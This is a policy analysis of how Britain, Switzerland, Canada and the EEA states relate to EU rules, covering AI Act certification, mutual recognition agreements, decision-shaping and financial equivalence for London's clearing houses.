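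### What the AI Act allows

Under Article 39 of the Act, a foreign certifier can be accepted only if its country has an agreement with the EU. The certifier does not have to meet every requirement for notified bodies, the organisations that EU states designate to carry out independent checks, if it ensures "an equivalent level of compliance". A foreign certifier could not meet them all, because Article 31 requires notified bodies to be established under the law of a member state.

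The other requirements concern competence and independence. A notified body must:

- have permanent staff who know the relevant types of AI and data;
- be independent of the provider and its competitors;
- stay out of designing, marketing or advising on high-risk AI systems;
- keep companies' information confidential and normally carry liability insurance;
- join in coordination between notified bodies and keep up with the standards.

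The ban on consultancy could exclude some experienced evaluators. A London company that advises developers on fixing their high-risk systems could not also certify such systems, even if Britain had an agreement with the EU.

Recital 127, a paragraph in the Act's preamble, links recognition to the EU's commitments at the World Trade Organization. According to the recital, the European Commission should "actively explore" suitable international instruments and, in particular, pursue mutual recognition agreements. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties on their own. The Commission has not announced negotiations on AI certificates with any country.

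In 2023 the European Commission listed agreements with Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, Switzerland and the United States. They differ widely in scope. According to the OECD, Japan's covers electrical products, radio and telecommunications equipment, and good practice in laboratories and medicines manufacturing. New Zealand's also covers machinery, medical devices and pressure equipment. Most of these agreements are more than twenty years old, and none is known to mention AI.

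European testers would gain little from a new mutual recognition agreement limited to AI. Such an agreement opens each market to the other side's testers, but Britain and Canada have no general AI law that requires a certificate. The EU would gain more from an agreement on products such as medical devices, for which both sides require certificates.

Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein are in the EEA, so they don't depend on Article 39 in the same way as other non-EU countries. *Importing products into the EU*, published by KAN, a German body that deals with workplace safety standards, explains that EEA states have the same rights as EU members on conformity assessment. DNV, a Norwegian certifier, is already a notified body for medical devices. Once the AI Act is part of the EEA agreement, Norway will be able to designate bodies to check AI systems too.

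### Which systems need an outside check

The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out who checks each type of high-risk system. The Digital Omnibus (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) amended the part on regulated products.

| High-risk system | Who checks it before sale |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration | The provider |
| Biometric systems whose provider has fully applied the harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
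| Biometric systems where standards are missing or the provider has applied only part of them | A notified body, or a public authority if the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities |
| Medical devices, lifts, toys and similar products | Whoever the product's own law requires |
| Cars, aircraft and machinery | Whoever the product's own law requires, once the EU has added AI requirements to those laws |

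A Toronto company that sells recruitment software in the EU is in the first group. It checks its own system, signs a declaration that the system complies and appoints a representative in the EU. It can hire a Canadian laboratory to test for bias and put the results in its technical file, and it needs no treaty to do so. An EU authority that later investigates the company can accept or reject the laboratory's findings.

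Makers of biometric systems depend on standards being drafted by a committee called JTC 21, which has finished only the one on quality management. If the others aren't ready by December 2027, when the requirements for stand-alone systems start to apply, every maker of a high-risk biometric system will need an outside check by a notified body. Demand for these bodies would then be highest while the EU still had little experience of designating them.

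AI in a regulated product counts as high-risk only if the product's own law requires a check by an outside body, even when the AI performs a safety function. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), who work for the German body that accredits testers, criticise this rule in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, which maps the procedures for each type of product. They argue that adding AI can make a product more dangerous than its old classification assumed. Most custom-made medical devices, for example, need no outside check, although some belong to the higher risk classes.

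The Omnibus also confirms that a manufacturer with the right to check its own product by following standards keeps that right when it adds AI. To use it, the manufacturer must also follow standards that cover all the AI requirements.

### A British maker of diagnostic software

Medical software is where a foreign certificate would be most useful. Suppose that a small company in Leeds makes software that marks possible tumours on chest X-rays, and wants to sell it to hospitals in Spain. EU law treats the software as a medical device. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that most AI-based diagnostic software needs a check by a notified body, which also makes it high-risk under the AI Act. The company would go through these steps:

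1. It works out the software's risk class under the Medical Devices Regulation and confirms that it needs a notified body.
2. It appoints an authorised representative in the EU, as any manufacturer from a third country must.
3. It gathers clinical evidence for the device rules, and evidence on data quality, human oversight, accuracy and the other AI requirements. One quality management system can cover both laws.
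4. It applies to a notified body of its choice. Bodies already designated for medical devices can check the AI requirements too, if the authorities have assessed their independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.
5. The notified body examines the quality management system and the technical file. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, it can get access to the training data, run its own tests and, if other methods fail, inspect the model itself.
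6. If the software passes, the notified body issues a certificate. The company signs the declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the device.
7. After sale, the company monitors the software and reports serious incidents. A substantial modification needs a new assessment, but changes to a learning system that the company described in advance do not.

The AI requirements apply to this software from 2 August 2028. A version the company puts on the EU market before then does not have to meet them until its design changes significantly, but it must still meet the medical-device rules.

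The certificate has to come from a body inside the single market, but that body may have a foreign owner. BSI certifies medical devices for the EU through a Dutch subsidiary. The Leeds company could therefore hire a British-owned certifier that answers to Dutch authorities. British certifiers can enter the EU market this way without any agreement, if they can afford to run a second organisation.

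An agreement on both medical devices and AI would mostly change step 4. An approved body in Britain could issue the certificate, and the company might no longer need a representative in the EU. The company would still have to meet the same requirements and produce the same evidence. It would save most if one certifier could audit it for the British and EU markets in a single visit. An agreement on medical devices alone would be less useful, because a British body could approve the device but not its AI, and the company would still need an EU body.

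A report from Britain's AI Security Institute on the model behind the software could go into the technical file, but it could not replace the certificate. The institute does not certify medical products.

A shortage of certifiers is one reason for the EU to consider foreign ones. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, expected bottlenecks and warned that certifiers were unlikely to be designated under the AI Act in time. Approved bodies in Britain or Switzerland could take some of the work, but they would also need to hire AI specialists and pass an assessment, so they might not be ready any sooner.

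Medical Device Network reported that the Commission has planned to take medical devices out of the AI Act's direct scope and have notified bodies assess them entirely under the device rules. The Omnibus kept them in scope. If the Commission's plan became law, an agreement on medical devices might be enough, because the device rules would include any AI requirements.

### How Switzerland lost recognition for medical devices

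Switzerland has a far broader agreement with the EU than the other partners do. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026), it covers 20 product sectors, which account for 76% of the industrial products Switzerland exports to the EU. Unlike the Japanese agreement, it rests on Swiss product rules that are equivalent to the EU's. When the EU changes a law, both sides need to update the agreement.

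In 2021 the EU and Switzerland failed to update their agreement for medical devices. The new Medical Devices Regulation took full effect on 26 May and replaced the directives on which the agreement was based. The European Commission's *Notice to Stakeholders* (2021), published that day, explained why the EU had refused a full update. Since 2014 the two sides had been negotiating a broader framework that would commit Switzerland to following changes in EU law and to a procedure for settling disputes. The Commission described the agreement as a form of access to the single market and would not fully update it without the framework.

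In March 2021, the EU offered to keep recognising existing certificates until May 2024 at the latest, but the EU and Switzerland did not agree on this in time. The Swiss government broke off the talks on the framework on the day the recognition lapsed.

Swiss manufacturers immediately had the same status as manufacturers from any other third country. Their new medium- and high-risk devices needed a certificate from an EU body, and existing certificates from Swiss bodies were no longer valid in the EU. Manufacturers could still use certificates from EU bodies, but they had to appoint an EU representative and change their labels. A year later, recognition also ended for in vitro diagnostic devices, such as blood tests, according to Swiss Medtech's *Notice from the European Commission*.

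Switzerland bore more of the cost than the EU. *EU-Switzerland*, a trade news item that cites a German press release, reported that 46% of Switzerland's medical-device exports went to the EU, while only 5% of the EU's went to Switzerland. Switzerland also kept accepting EU certificates because its hospitals needed the products. The EU could therefore apply pressure at little cost to its own companies.

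The lapse also ended Switzerland's participation in the EU's joint surveillance of medical devices, which made it harder for Swiss officials to get information about unsafe products. If an AI agreement included the exchange of incident reports, its lapse could have a similar effect.

The EU and Switzerland signed a new package of agreements in early 2026. It would commit Switzerland to keep its product rules equivalent to the EU's as these change, and let either side take an unresolved dispute to arbitration. MedTech Europe's *European and Swiss medtech industry welcomes EU–Switzerland agreement package* (2026) welcomed the planned update for medical devices. Swissinfo's *Swiss Senate gives clear backing to EU treaty package* (2026) reported that the upper house of the Swiss parliament backed the package in principle in September by 29 votes to 15.

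The European Parliament approved the package with Switzerland on 25 November with 584 votes in favour (Le News, *European Parliament approves new deal with Switzerland*, 2026). But the Swiss lower house had not yet debated it, and two of its committees disagreed about the rules for a public vote (Le News, *Swiss parliament split over how to put EU deals to a vote*, 2026). Swiss medical devices will not regain full recognition until the package takes effect.

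The package would not automatically solve the problem for AI. According to an analysis on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, the existing agreement doesn't cover the AI Act's requirements. A Swiss product with high-risk AI would therefore need a separate assessment by an EU body, even if a Swiss body had already approved the rest of the product. The Omnibus has postponed this problem until August 2028.

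Switzerland's approach to AI also makes an extension harder. In a 2025 overview of the government's options, the Swiss federal administration said that rules modelled on the AI Act could ease access to the EU market but would bring heavy regulation, and the government chose a lighter approach. CMS's *Switzerland to ratify Europe's landmark AI Framework Convention* mentions a recognition agreement for AI Act assessments as a possible extra measure. If the new agreement were modelled on the existing one, Switzerland would need equivalent rules for at least the AI inside regulated products.

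The Omnibus may make it easier for the EU to accept Swiss checks of AI in machinery. The EU will write the AI requirements for machines into its Machinery Regulation, and machinery is already one of the Swiss agreement's 20 sectors. If both sides added the new regulation to the agreement, Swiss bodies might be able to check the AI along with the machine. The EU would have to agree to the update, and the Swiss government has used machinery as its example of the harm another refusal could cause.

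### What Britain's and Canada's trade agreements provide

Britain's Trade and Cooperation Agreement with the EU, which took effect in 2021, does not provide for general mutual recognition of conformity assessment. British negotiators had asked for it and pointed to the EU's deal with Canada. The EU refused, and its chief negotiator, Michel Barnier, argued against letting Britain remain a certification hub for the single market. The agreement provides for recognition in a few areas, including official inspections of medicine factories, but not for medical devices or AI.

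Britain has chosen to accept the EU's CE mark on many products without getting the same treatment in return. A German diagnostic company can therefore use its EU certificate in Britain, at least for a transitional period, while one in Leeds needs an EU certificate to sell in Germany.

Canada's arrangement is more generous. In 2017, a protocol to its trade agreement with the EU (CETA) replaced the older recognition agreement. Under the protocol, each side accepts results from approved bodies on the other's territory for a list of goods that includes toys, machinery, radio equipment, electrical equipment and recreational boats. Medical devices are on a second list of goods that the two sides may add later.

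The protocol lists categories of goods, not particular EU laws. Canada could therefore argue that an approved laboratory in Toronto may check a toy against every EU requirement that applies to the toy, including those on AI. The EU could reply that the laboratory's approval doesn't extend to AI, and that Article 39 still requires the laboratory to match the standard of a notified body. Neither side is known to have tested these arguments. Canada's argument would not help makers of stand-alone software, such as face-recognition systems, because such software is not on the list.

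### Evaluations of general-purpose models

No treaty provides for recognising evaluations of general-purpose models, and Article 39 could not be used for this because it covers the work of notified bodies, which check high-risk systems. A developer doesn't need a certificate to release a general-purpose model in the EU, so there is no EU certificate that a foreign one could replace.

The AI Office judges whether developers are meeting their continuing duties. The Code of Practice can help developers show that they are, but according to the preamble to the Omnibus, such codes give no presumption of conformity.

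For general-purpose AI models, the nearest equivalent to certification is an outside check of systems built on them. If a company builds a biometric system on its own general-purpose model and the system needs such a check, the AI Office is responsible for it but must entrust the work to notified bodies, which act on the Commission's behalf. The check covers the system as sold, not everything the underlying model can do.

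Recognising model evaluations would also be hard in practice. A laboratory that tests a lift can compare it with fixed limits, but the Act sets no pass mark for how much help a model may give someone who wants to build a weapon. Government institutes have obtained different scores from the same model by giving it different instructions. Before the EU could accept a British result, the two sides would need a common test method, a common threshold and a way to approve testers.

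In finance, the Commission can declare another country's rules equivalent to the EU's, but the AI Act gives it no such power. The European Medicines Agency's *Mutual recognition agreements (MRA)* describes a system in which authorities rely on each other's inspections of medicine factories. That is closer to what AISI and the AI Office would need, because public bodies do the work on both sides. But medicines inspectors work to detailed manufacturing rules that took decades to develop. The law also requires factories to let them in, while AISI needs a developer's consent.

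For now, the AI Office can consider a foreign evaluation as evidence. A developer can include AISI's findings in its own report if its agreement with AISI allows that, and the AI Office can decide how much weight to give them. The Office could also publish guidance on which evaluators and methods it will normally rely on. That would spare developers some repeated testing without requiring a treaty, and the Office could still run its own tests when it doubted a result.

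## What say do countries get when they follow EU rules without a vote?

Countries outside the EU that agree to follow its rules can comment while the Commission prepares a rule, but they cannot vote on it. Norway and Iceland have worked this way since 1994, and Liechtenstein since 1995. Switzerland has signed agreements on similar terms for parts of its trade with the EU, and in November 2026 Britain agreed to do so for food and carbon emissions. Of these countries, only Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein are due to take on the AI Act.

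Officials call the right to comment "decision-shaping". A country's promise to keep up with the rules as they change is "dynamic alignment".

### How an EU law reaches Norway

Article 99 of the EEA Agreement requires the Commission to seek informal advice from Norwegian, Icelandic and Liechtenstein experts in the same way as from experts in EU states. A Norwegian official can therefore debate a first draft with a Danish one in a Commission expert group. The three governments can also send joint written comments and raise a proposal in the EEA Joint Committee, where they meet the EU's representatives.

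Their access narrows once the Commission has published its proposal. The Council and the Parliament amend and adopt the law, and Norway has no seat in either. Its diplomats can still talk to friendly governments and members of the Parliament, as any lobbyist can.

After the EU has adopted a law, the three countries work out whether it belongs in the EEA Agreement and whether it needs adapting. The Joint Committee then adds it to one of the agreement's annexes. The three must take a common position in the committee, so Iceland can delay a law that Norway wants. The Norwegian parliament must also consent to important changes.

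Norway can refuse a new EU law, but its companies could then lose access to the part of the market that the law affects. If the Joint Committee can't agree on the law in time, the agreement provides for suspending the affected part of the annex. In 2011 the Norwegian government said it would reject an EU directive that opened postal services to more competition. A new government accepted the directive two years later, before any suspension. No Norwegian government has gone through with a refusal.

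The Commission also writes detailed rules after a law has passed, assisted by committees of national officials. Norwegians can help prepare these rules and speak in the committees, but only EU states vote. Technical knowledge is most useful at this stage. Under the AI Act, for example, the Commission can change the computing threshold above which it presumes a model carries systemic risk, and a Norwegian expert with good evidence could affect the new figure.

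### The AI Act in the EEA

The EU marked the AI Act as relevant to the EEA. Until the EEA Joint Committee adds it to the EEA Agreement, it applies to Norwegian companies in the same way as to Canadian ones.

The negotiators have to settle who would enforce the Act in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. The Commission's AI Office can investigate and fine the providers of general-purpose models directly, but the three countries joined the EEA on the understanding that a separate body in Brussels, the EFTA Surveillance Authority, would police them. Either that body would need some of the AI Office's powers, or the three countries would have to accept the Commission's authority over companies on their territory.

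Norway began preparing without waiting for the Joint Committee. In June 2025 its government published a draft law that would make the AI Act law in Norway, with the communications authority, Nkom, as the coordinating supervisor. The government hoped the law would take effect by late summer 2026, close to the original start date for the high-risk requirements. The EU then amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus in July 2026, so the EEA countries have to adopt those changes as well.

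Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein attend the AI Board as observers. They can speak, but only the 27 member states vote on the Board's formal opinions. When the Board assessed the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, for example, Norway could comment but not vote.

They have more say in the expert bodies. Their standards bodies' votes on the Act's standards count, and the Scientific Panel reserves places for their nationals. Neither is true of Britain or Switzerland.

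Early consultation can also miss important parts of a law, as it did with the AI Act. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 contained no rules for general-purpose models. The Council and the Parliament added them in 2022 and 2023, when such models had become far more capable and, after the release of ChatGPT, far better known. They therefore wrote the chapter that matters most for AI safety at a stage where Norway had no seat, however good its experts' advice had been in 2020.

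### What Norway's own reviews found

Norwegian governments have twice asked independent committees to examine the EEA Agreement. The first, led by the law professor Fredrik Sejersted, reported in 2012. It calculated that Norway had taken on about three-quarters of the EU law that applied in a fully participating member state. It judged that the agreement had worked well economically but poorly for democracy, because Norway had to follow rules on many subjects without significant influence on the decisions behind them. Norwegians sometimes call this "fax democracy", as if new laws arrived from Brussels by fax.

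The second committee, led by the researcher Line Eldring, reported in April 2024. It found that the agreement had served Norway well and didn't recommend replacing it. But it wanted Norwegian ministries to engage earlier and choose their priorities more carefully, since they can't follow every proposal closely.

Both committees accepted that Norway has less influence than a member state, and neither found that decision-shaping makes up for the lack of a vote. A country that prepares well can still improve a technical detail. Norway is small and has few people who test advanced AI, so its record may understate what Britain could do with the same rights, since Britain has an institute that the EU wants to learn from.

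### Switzerland's narrower commitments

On 12 February 2025, the Swiss government decided to ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention and not to pursue a general AI law. It wants to change existing laws sector by sector and limit cross-sector rules to matters that affect fundamental rights, such as data protection. It asked its ministries to draft a bill by the end of 2026 covering transparency, data protection, non-discrimination and supervision. The convention's duties would apply mainly to public authorities, while companies would face a mix of legal rules and voluntary commitments.

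Switzerland therefore keeps its freedom to regulate AI differently, but has no formal right to a say on the AI Act.

The EU-Swiss package of 2026 would give Switzerland a right to be consulted on other subjects. The package covers agreements on the free movement of people, air and land transport, and product certificates, and adds new ones on electricity and food safety. Swiss experts would help the Commission prepare new rules in these fields. Switzerland would commit to adopting the rules, but its parliament, or voters in a referendum, could still reject a particular one. The EU could then take compensating measures, and an arbitration tribunal could decide whether these were proportionate.

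The Swiss government wanted that last protection after the EU let recognition of Swiss medical-device certificates lapse in 2021. It would limit how far the EU could retaliate in a dispute, which matters more to a small country than a promise of early consultation. The package isn't in force because Switzerland hasn't approved it yet.

If the EU and Switzerland later brought AI requirements for machinery into their agreement on product certificates, Swiss experts could gain a say on those requirements. They would still have no say on the AI Act's rules for recruitment software or advanced models.

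### A treaty that outsiders helped to write

Non-members had much more say over the Council of Europe convention, because the EU was only one of the parties negotiating it. The others were the Council of Europe's 46 member states and eleven more countries, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Australia. A Swiss official, Thomas Schneider, chaired the negotiating committee. Companies, academics and campaign groups took part without a vote.

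The treaty opened for signature in September 2024, and the EU, Britain, Norway, Iceland and the United States were among the first to sign. A briefing for the European Parliament, *EU-UK digital cooperation* (Niestadt, 2026), lists the treaty among the main points of contact between Britain and the EU on AI.

Countries outside the EU changed the convention's text. The United States pressed for it to cover only public authorities, while the European Commission wanted it to cover companies too. Under the compromise, every party must apply the convention to its public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each party can apply the convention's obligations or address the risks in other ways.

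The convention has little effect on the AI Act, however. EU states apply EU law among themselves, and the EU regards the Act as its main way of carrying out the convention. A British or Canadian idea in the convention therefore binds the EU only as a broad principle, such as transparency or the right to challenge a decision. The convention contains no technical tests for models and gives no one access to the EU market.

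### What Britain agreed in 2025 and 2026

Britain left the single market in 2020 partly to avoid following rules it had no vote on. At a summit with the EU on 19 May 2025, it agreed to follow such rules on a few subjects. The summit's "Common Understanding" set out plans for agreements on food and agricultural standards, emissions trading and youth mobility, among others. Niestadt notes that the summit's joint statement did not explicitly mention digital policy. A separate security partnership provides for exchanges on the responsible use of AI in security and defence, according to techUK, the trade association for British technology companies.

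The UK and the EU announced the finished agreements on food, emissions trading and youth mobility at a second summit, on 20 November 2026. Peers (2026), in *The ‘Goldilocks’ reset of UK/EU relations*, observes that the deals partly reverse the main features of the Brexit that the previous government negotiated. They bring back alignment with EU law, payments into the EU budget and a role for the EU's Court of Justice.

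The food agreement has the widest reach. The European Commission's draft *Agreement between the European Union and the United Kingdom* would apply the same rules on food safety, animal health, plant health and related subjects in Britain as in the EU "at all times". Britain would also have to follow the EU's interpretation of those rules, so a judgment in a case between two EU parties could change British practice.

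Fella (2026), in *UK–EU SPS and ETS agreements*, explains for the House of Commons Library how the food and emissions agreements work:

- Britain can contribute to EU policy on rules it will have to follow, but does not take part in decisions or votes in the Council or the Parliament.
- If Britain does not agree to take on a new EU law within an agreement's scope, the EU can adopt "appropriate temporary measures".
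- Independent arbitrators settle disputes, and the Court of Justice interprets any question of EU law that comes up.
- If one side ignores a ruling, the other may be able to suspend parts of either agreement or of the wider trade agreement. A quarrel over pesticides could therefore affect trade in other goods.
- A side that ends the food agreement in its first ten years must pay the other's costs of rebuilding border checks, unless the other side's serious breach caused the termination.

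The three agreements enter into force only once Britain and the EU have ratified all of them, although the two sides could agree to apply the food and emissions agreements provisionally before then. Ending the food agreement also ends the youth scheme. These links make the deal more stable but make it harder for Britain to leave one part over a new rule it dislikes.

Britain will pay towards the EU agencies, information systems and other activities that it takes part in under the food agreement. To join the EU's electricity market, which the two sides are still negotiating, Britain would also have to contribute to regional development in the EU. Britain's earlier attempt to join SAFE, an EU defence fund, failed. The British parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee agreed in *UK-EU relations a decade on* (2026) that the reported price of joining was too high. British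 companies can still supply up to 35% of the content of SAFE contracts without an agreement.

The table compares the terms for the three groups of countries. The Swiss and British agreements are not yet in force.

| | Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein | Switzerland | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Most of the single market | Certain agreements, including product certificates | Food and emissions trading |
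| Vote on EU laws | None | None | None |
| If it refuses a rule | Suspension of the affected part of the EEA Agreement | Proportionate compensating measures | "Appropriate temporary measures" |
| Disputes | Joint Committee; the EFTA Court hears cases from the three countries | Arbitration, with the Court of Justice interpreting EU law | Arbitration, with the Court of Justice interpreting EU law |
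| Payments | About €3.3 billion for 2021–2028, mostly from Norway, for poorer EU states | 350 million francs a year for 2030–2036, for EU states | Costs of the EU activities it joins |

The British government expects the emissions link to start on 1 January 2028 and the food agreement on 1 March 2028. The Cabinet Office's *‘Cutting Costs’ (European Partnership) Bill* (2026) puts the gains at up to £5.1 billion a year from the food agreement and £3.8 billion from the emissions link by 2040. Burnham (2026), in *PM speech at UK-EU Summit*, gave a figure of £17 billion, or up to 0.5% of GDP, for the whole deal.

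### What the summit offered on AI

Neither agreement covers AI. The summit's *Joint Statement of the European Union and the United Kingdom* (Council of the European Union, 2026) is mostly about other matters, and its opening pages deal with Ukraine, the Middle East and defence. The part relevant to AI is a "digital partnership" that the two sides plan to launch in 2027. Shepherd (2026) reported in *UK-EU ‘digital partnership’ proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders* that it could cover AI safety, digital wallets, quantum computing and secure connectivity.

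The leaders promised to cooperate on technology "while safeguarding our regulatory autonomy", so they are not planning dynamic alignment on AI. The statement isn't legally binding, and they haven't yet decided how the partnership will work.

Canada already has a digital partnership with the EU, and its partnership council first met in Montréal in December 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Joint Statement of the first meeting of the Canada-European Union Digital Partnership* (2025). Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, co-chaired the meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for the AI Act. Regular meetings with her are useful, but they don't give Canadian experts the role that EEA countries have in preparing new rules.

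Britain has a more practical precedent in online safety. In May 2024 the Commission signed an arrangement with Ofcom, the British communications regulator, to help each side enforce its own law on online platforms. Niestadt describes plans for joint training, expert dialogues and studies on subjects such as age-appropriate design. AISI and the AI Office could try something similar for model testing without either side having to adopt the other's rules. The main obstacle is that AISI, unlike Ofcom, doesn't enforce a law, so the AI Office would be sharing information with a body that has no duty to act on it.

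Many EU rules on goods already apply in Northern Ireland under the Windsor Framework, which keeps its land border with Ireland open. They include rules on medicines, measuring instruments and toys (Doherty, *Mapping the Windsor Framework and UK-EU Reset*, 2026). The AI Act sets requirements for AI in toys, so the UK and the EU have to decide how the Act fits with the Framework. In early 2026 they were still discussing this and hoped to reach a conclusion "at pace", according to the UK Government. If they added the Act to the Framework, Northern Ireland would follow EU rules on AI while the rest of the UK did not.

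### Would a similar deal on AI be worth having?

Several people in British politics and business want the new relationship with the EU to include technology, though they have mostly asked for something looser than the food agreement. In June 2026 Peter Kyle, then business secretary, suggested that the two sides explore a technology partnership like Britain's deal with the United States (Martuscelli, 2026, *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU*). That deal began as an informal memorandum, so a similar one with the EU would not oblige Britain to adopt EU law.

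Martha Lane-Fox, an internet entrepreneur who sits in the upper house of the British parliament, argued in a House of Lords debate that trade, regulation and security all now depend on technology, and that a lasting reset of UK-EU relations had to reflect this (*Resetting the UK-EU Relationship (European Affairs Committee Report)*, 2026).

Companies worry mostly about market access. *Protecting Sovereignty Through Partnership* (2026), by the trade association techUK, criticises the EU for treating nationality as a substitute for trust as it tries to rely less on foreign technology. It estimates that shutting Britain out of European technology markets could cost up to £22.34 billion over five years. techUK represents companies that would benefit from access. Its estimate covers technology markets in general, so it isn't a forecast of what Britain would gain by adopting the AI Act.

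That gain would probably be small. The food agreement saves money because it removes border checks, where a single health certificate can cost an exporter up to £200. Software doesn't go through these checks, and most makers of high-risk AI systems check their own products. Alignment would mainly help the minority that need outside certification, such as makers of medical software, and only if the EU also agreed to accept British certifiers.

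A better argument for a deal is that it would give Britain a formal channel for its expertise. That expertise now reaches the AI Office through people the British government doesn't choose, such as Scientific Panel members and staff who change jobs. With consultation rights like those in the food agreement, the government could send AISI's specialists to comment on a new computing threshold or incident-reporting rule before the Commission settled it. In return, Britain would have to accept the entire law, including the rules on recruitment and education, where AISI has much less to contribute.

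Opponents doubt that consultation is worth much. In the same House of Lords debate, Lord Jackson, a Conservative, called decision-shaping a "nebulous concept" and asked what would happen to British sovereignty and what role the EU's court would have. The draft agreements have since set out the arbitration procedure and the court's role in it, which answers part of his question. They also confirm that Britain will have no vote.

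Jackson used gene editing as his example, and the outcome supports his concern. England passed a law in 2023 to make it easier to develop and sell gene-edited crops. The food agreement protects British arrangements on "precision breeding" only until October 2029, after which British policy will depend on EU rules. A country that aligned on AI could lose its own approach in the same way, even if that approach worked well. Britain has less to lose on AI at the moment because it has no general AI law, but aligning would take away its freedom to write a different one after seeing how the EU's works.

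Alignment with EU rules could also harm Britain's relations with the US. Evidence to the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee included a warning that it might conflict with US trade talks, particularly on agricultural standards and AI regulation. Kirkwood (2026) explains in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* that the deal originally included aligning AI policy and developing standards together. Talks on the deal resumed in 2026, but the two governments still disagree about Britain's digital services tax and online safety rules. Britain could find it hard to promise AI policy alignment to both the EU and the US.

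AISI has more at stake than British industry if Britain adopts the AI Act. If adoption led the US government to interrupt AISI's access to unreleased models again, Britain would gain a formal voice in EU rule-making but lose some of the knowledge that makes the EU interested in its views. A looser arrangement between AISI and the AI Office carries less of this risk.

Britain may decide whether to follow EU AI rules for reasons unrelated to AI, though. Peers notes that the government has raised the possibility of joining the EU's customs union or single market, or of returning to full membership. If Britain joined the single market on terms like Norway's, it would also have to apply the AI Act.

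## How did British and Swiss influence on EU financial rules change?

Britain used to vote on EU financial rules and now discusses them with the European Commission about twice a year. Switzerland never had a vote, and in 2019 its stock exchange lost EU recognition during a dispute that had little to do with share trading. Both countries still help write the international standards behind much of EU financial law. The EU could not quickly replace London's clearing houses, which guarantee trades between banks, so they kept their EU customers.

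### Before Brexit

Until the end of 2020, a bank, insurer or fund manager with a British licence could sell its services across the European Economic Area (EEA) without applying for another one. The industry called this right a "passport". In 2016 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial markets, counted 5,476 British firms with at least one passport. About 8,000 firms from the rest of the EEA had one to operate in Britain.

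A passport only works if countries trust each other's supervisors, so the EU wrote increasingly detailed common rules. Since 2011, three agencies have drafted much of that detail for the Commission to adopt: the European Banking Authority, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) and one for insurance and pensions. National supervisors vote on their boards, and British supervisors voted on all three. The banking agency had its offices in London.

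British ideas went into some of the main laws. The EU's Solvency II rules for insurers, for example, drew on a system Britain had introduced a few years earlier, which based the capital an insurer must hold on its risks. A Briton, Jonathan Hill, was the EU commissioner for financial services from 2014 until he resigned after the 2016 referendum.

Britain could still be outvoted, as it was in 2013 when the other governments adopted a cap on bankers' bonuses. It challenged the cap in the EU's Court of Justice but dropped the case the next year. Britain did win some protection on banking standards. When the eurozone countries moved to a single bank supervisor, Britain feared that they would vote as a bloc in the European Banking Authority, so the EU agreed to a double count, in which a technical standard would also need a majority among the countries outside the new system. The double count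 for AI standards instead lets the EEA bodies override those from outside the EEA.

The European Banking Authority moved from London to Paris in June 2019. British officials lost their votes on EU rules when the UK left the EU on 31 January 2020. British financial firms kept their passport, which let them sell services across the EU, until the transition period ended on 31 December 2020.

### How equivalence works

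Without the passport, foreign financial firms reach EU customers mainly through equivalence decisions, in which the EU finds that another country's rules achieve the same result as its own. The EU makes and withdraws these decisions alone, whereas a mutual recognition agreement requires both sides to sign.

The Commission can do this only where a particular EU law gives it the power. Many laws don't, including those on ordinary bank lending and deposits. Where it has the power, the Commission compares the foreign rules with the EU's and looks at how the foreign authorities enforce them. It often sends the other government long questionnaires. It then submits a draft decision to a committee of member-state officials and, if they support it, adopts the decision. The foreign government has no vote.

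The law on clearing houses sets three conditions, which the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/215* (2025) applies to Britain:

- The country's binding rules must be equivalent to the EU's. Britain met this condition because it had copied the EU rules into its own law when it left.
- Supervision and enforcement must be effective and continuous. The Bank of England had supervised the clearing houses before Brexit and still did.
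- The country must have an equivalent system for recognising foreign clearing houses. The Commission accepted Britain's "at this point in time", but complained that a temporary British scheme gave the Bank of England too much discretion.

A positive decision covers the country's rules. ESMA then decides whether to recognise each clearing house.

The Commission can set an end date for an equivalence decision, as it did for Britain, or leave it open-ended. It can also amend, suspend or revoke a decision at any time. In July 2019 it withdrew equivalence from Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada and Singapore for credit-rating agencies because those countries' rules had not kept up with changes in EU law.

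Britain's financial rules were almost the same as the EU's at the start of 2021, but the Commission granted equivalence in only two areas, both for a limited time. It had examined Britain's answers in 28 areas and said that it needed to know how Britain planned to diverge. One of the two decisions, on settling share trades, lasted six months, long enough for Irish shares to move from a London system to one in Brussels. The other covered clearing houses.

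### London's clearing houses

A clearing house stands between the two sides of a trade. If a German bank and a French insurer agree a ten-year contract on interest rates, each contracts with the clearing house instead of with the other, so neither loses its money if the other fails. The clearing house collects collateral from both. Banks prefer to clear their trades in one place because gains on one contract can then offset losses on another, which reduces the collateral they need.

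According to the European Commission, a single clearing house in London handles more than 90% of the euro interest-rate derivatives that are cleared centrally and traded outside exchanges. A sudden ban on using it would have forced EU banks to move or close huge numbers of contracts at once, so the Commission has given Britain temporary permission three times.

| Date of decision | Expiry | Commission's reason |
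|---|---|---|
| 21 September 2020 | 30 June 2022 | To avoid an abrupt disruption when Britain left the single market |
| 8 February 2022 | 30 June 2025 | The first deadline left too little time to build up clearing in the EU |
| 30 January 2025 | 30 June 2028 | To give new rules on clearing in the EU time to work |

The permission covers only clearing houses that already existed in Britain on 31 December 2020. The Commission expects Britain to report every relevant change in its rules, and ESMA must have immediate access to information on matters such as collateral, default funds and stress tests. The EU therefore regularly receives British supervisory knowledge as a condition of market access, but Britain gets no say in the EU's rules in return.

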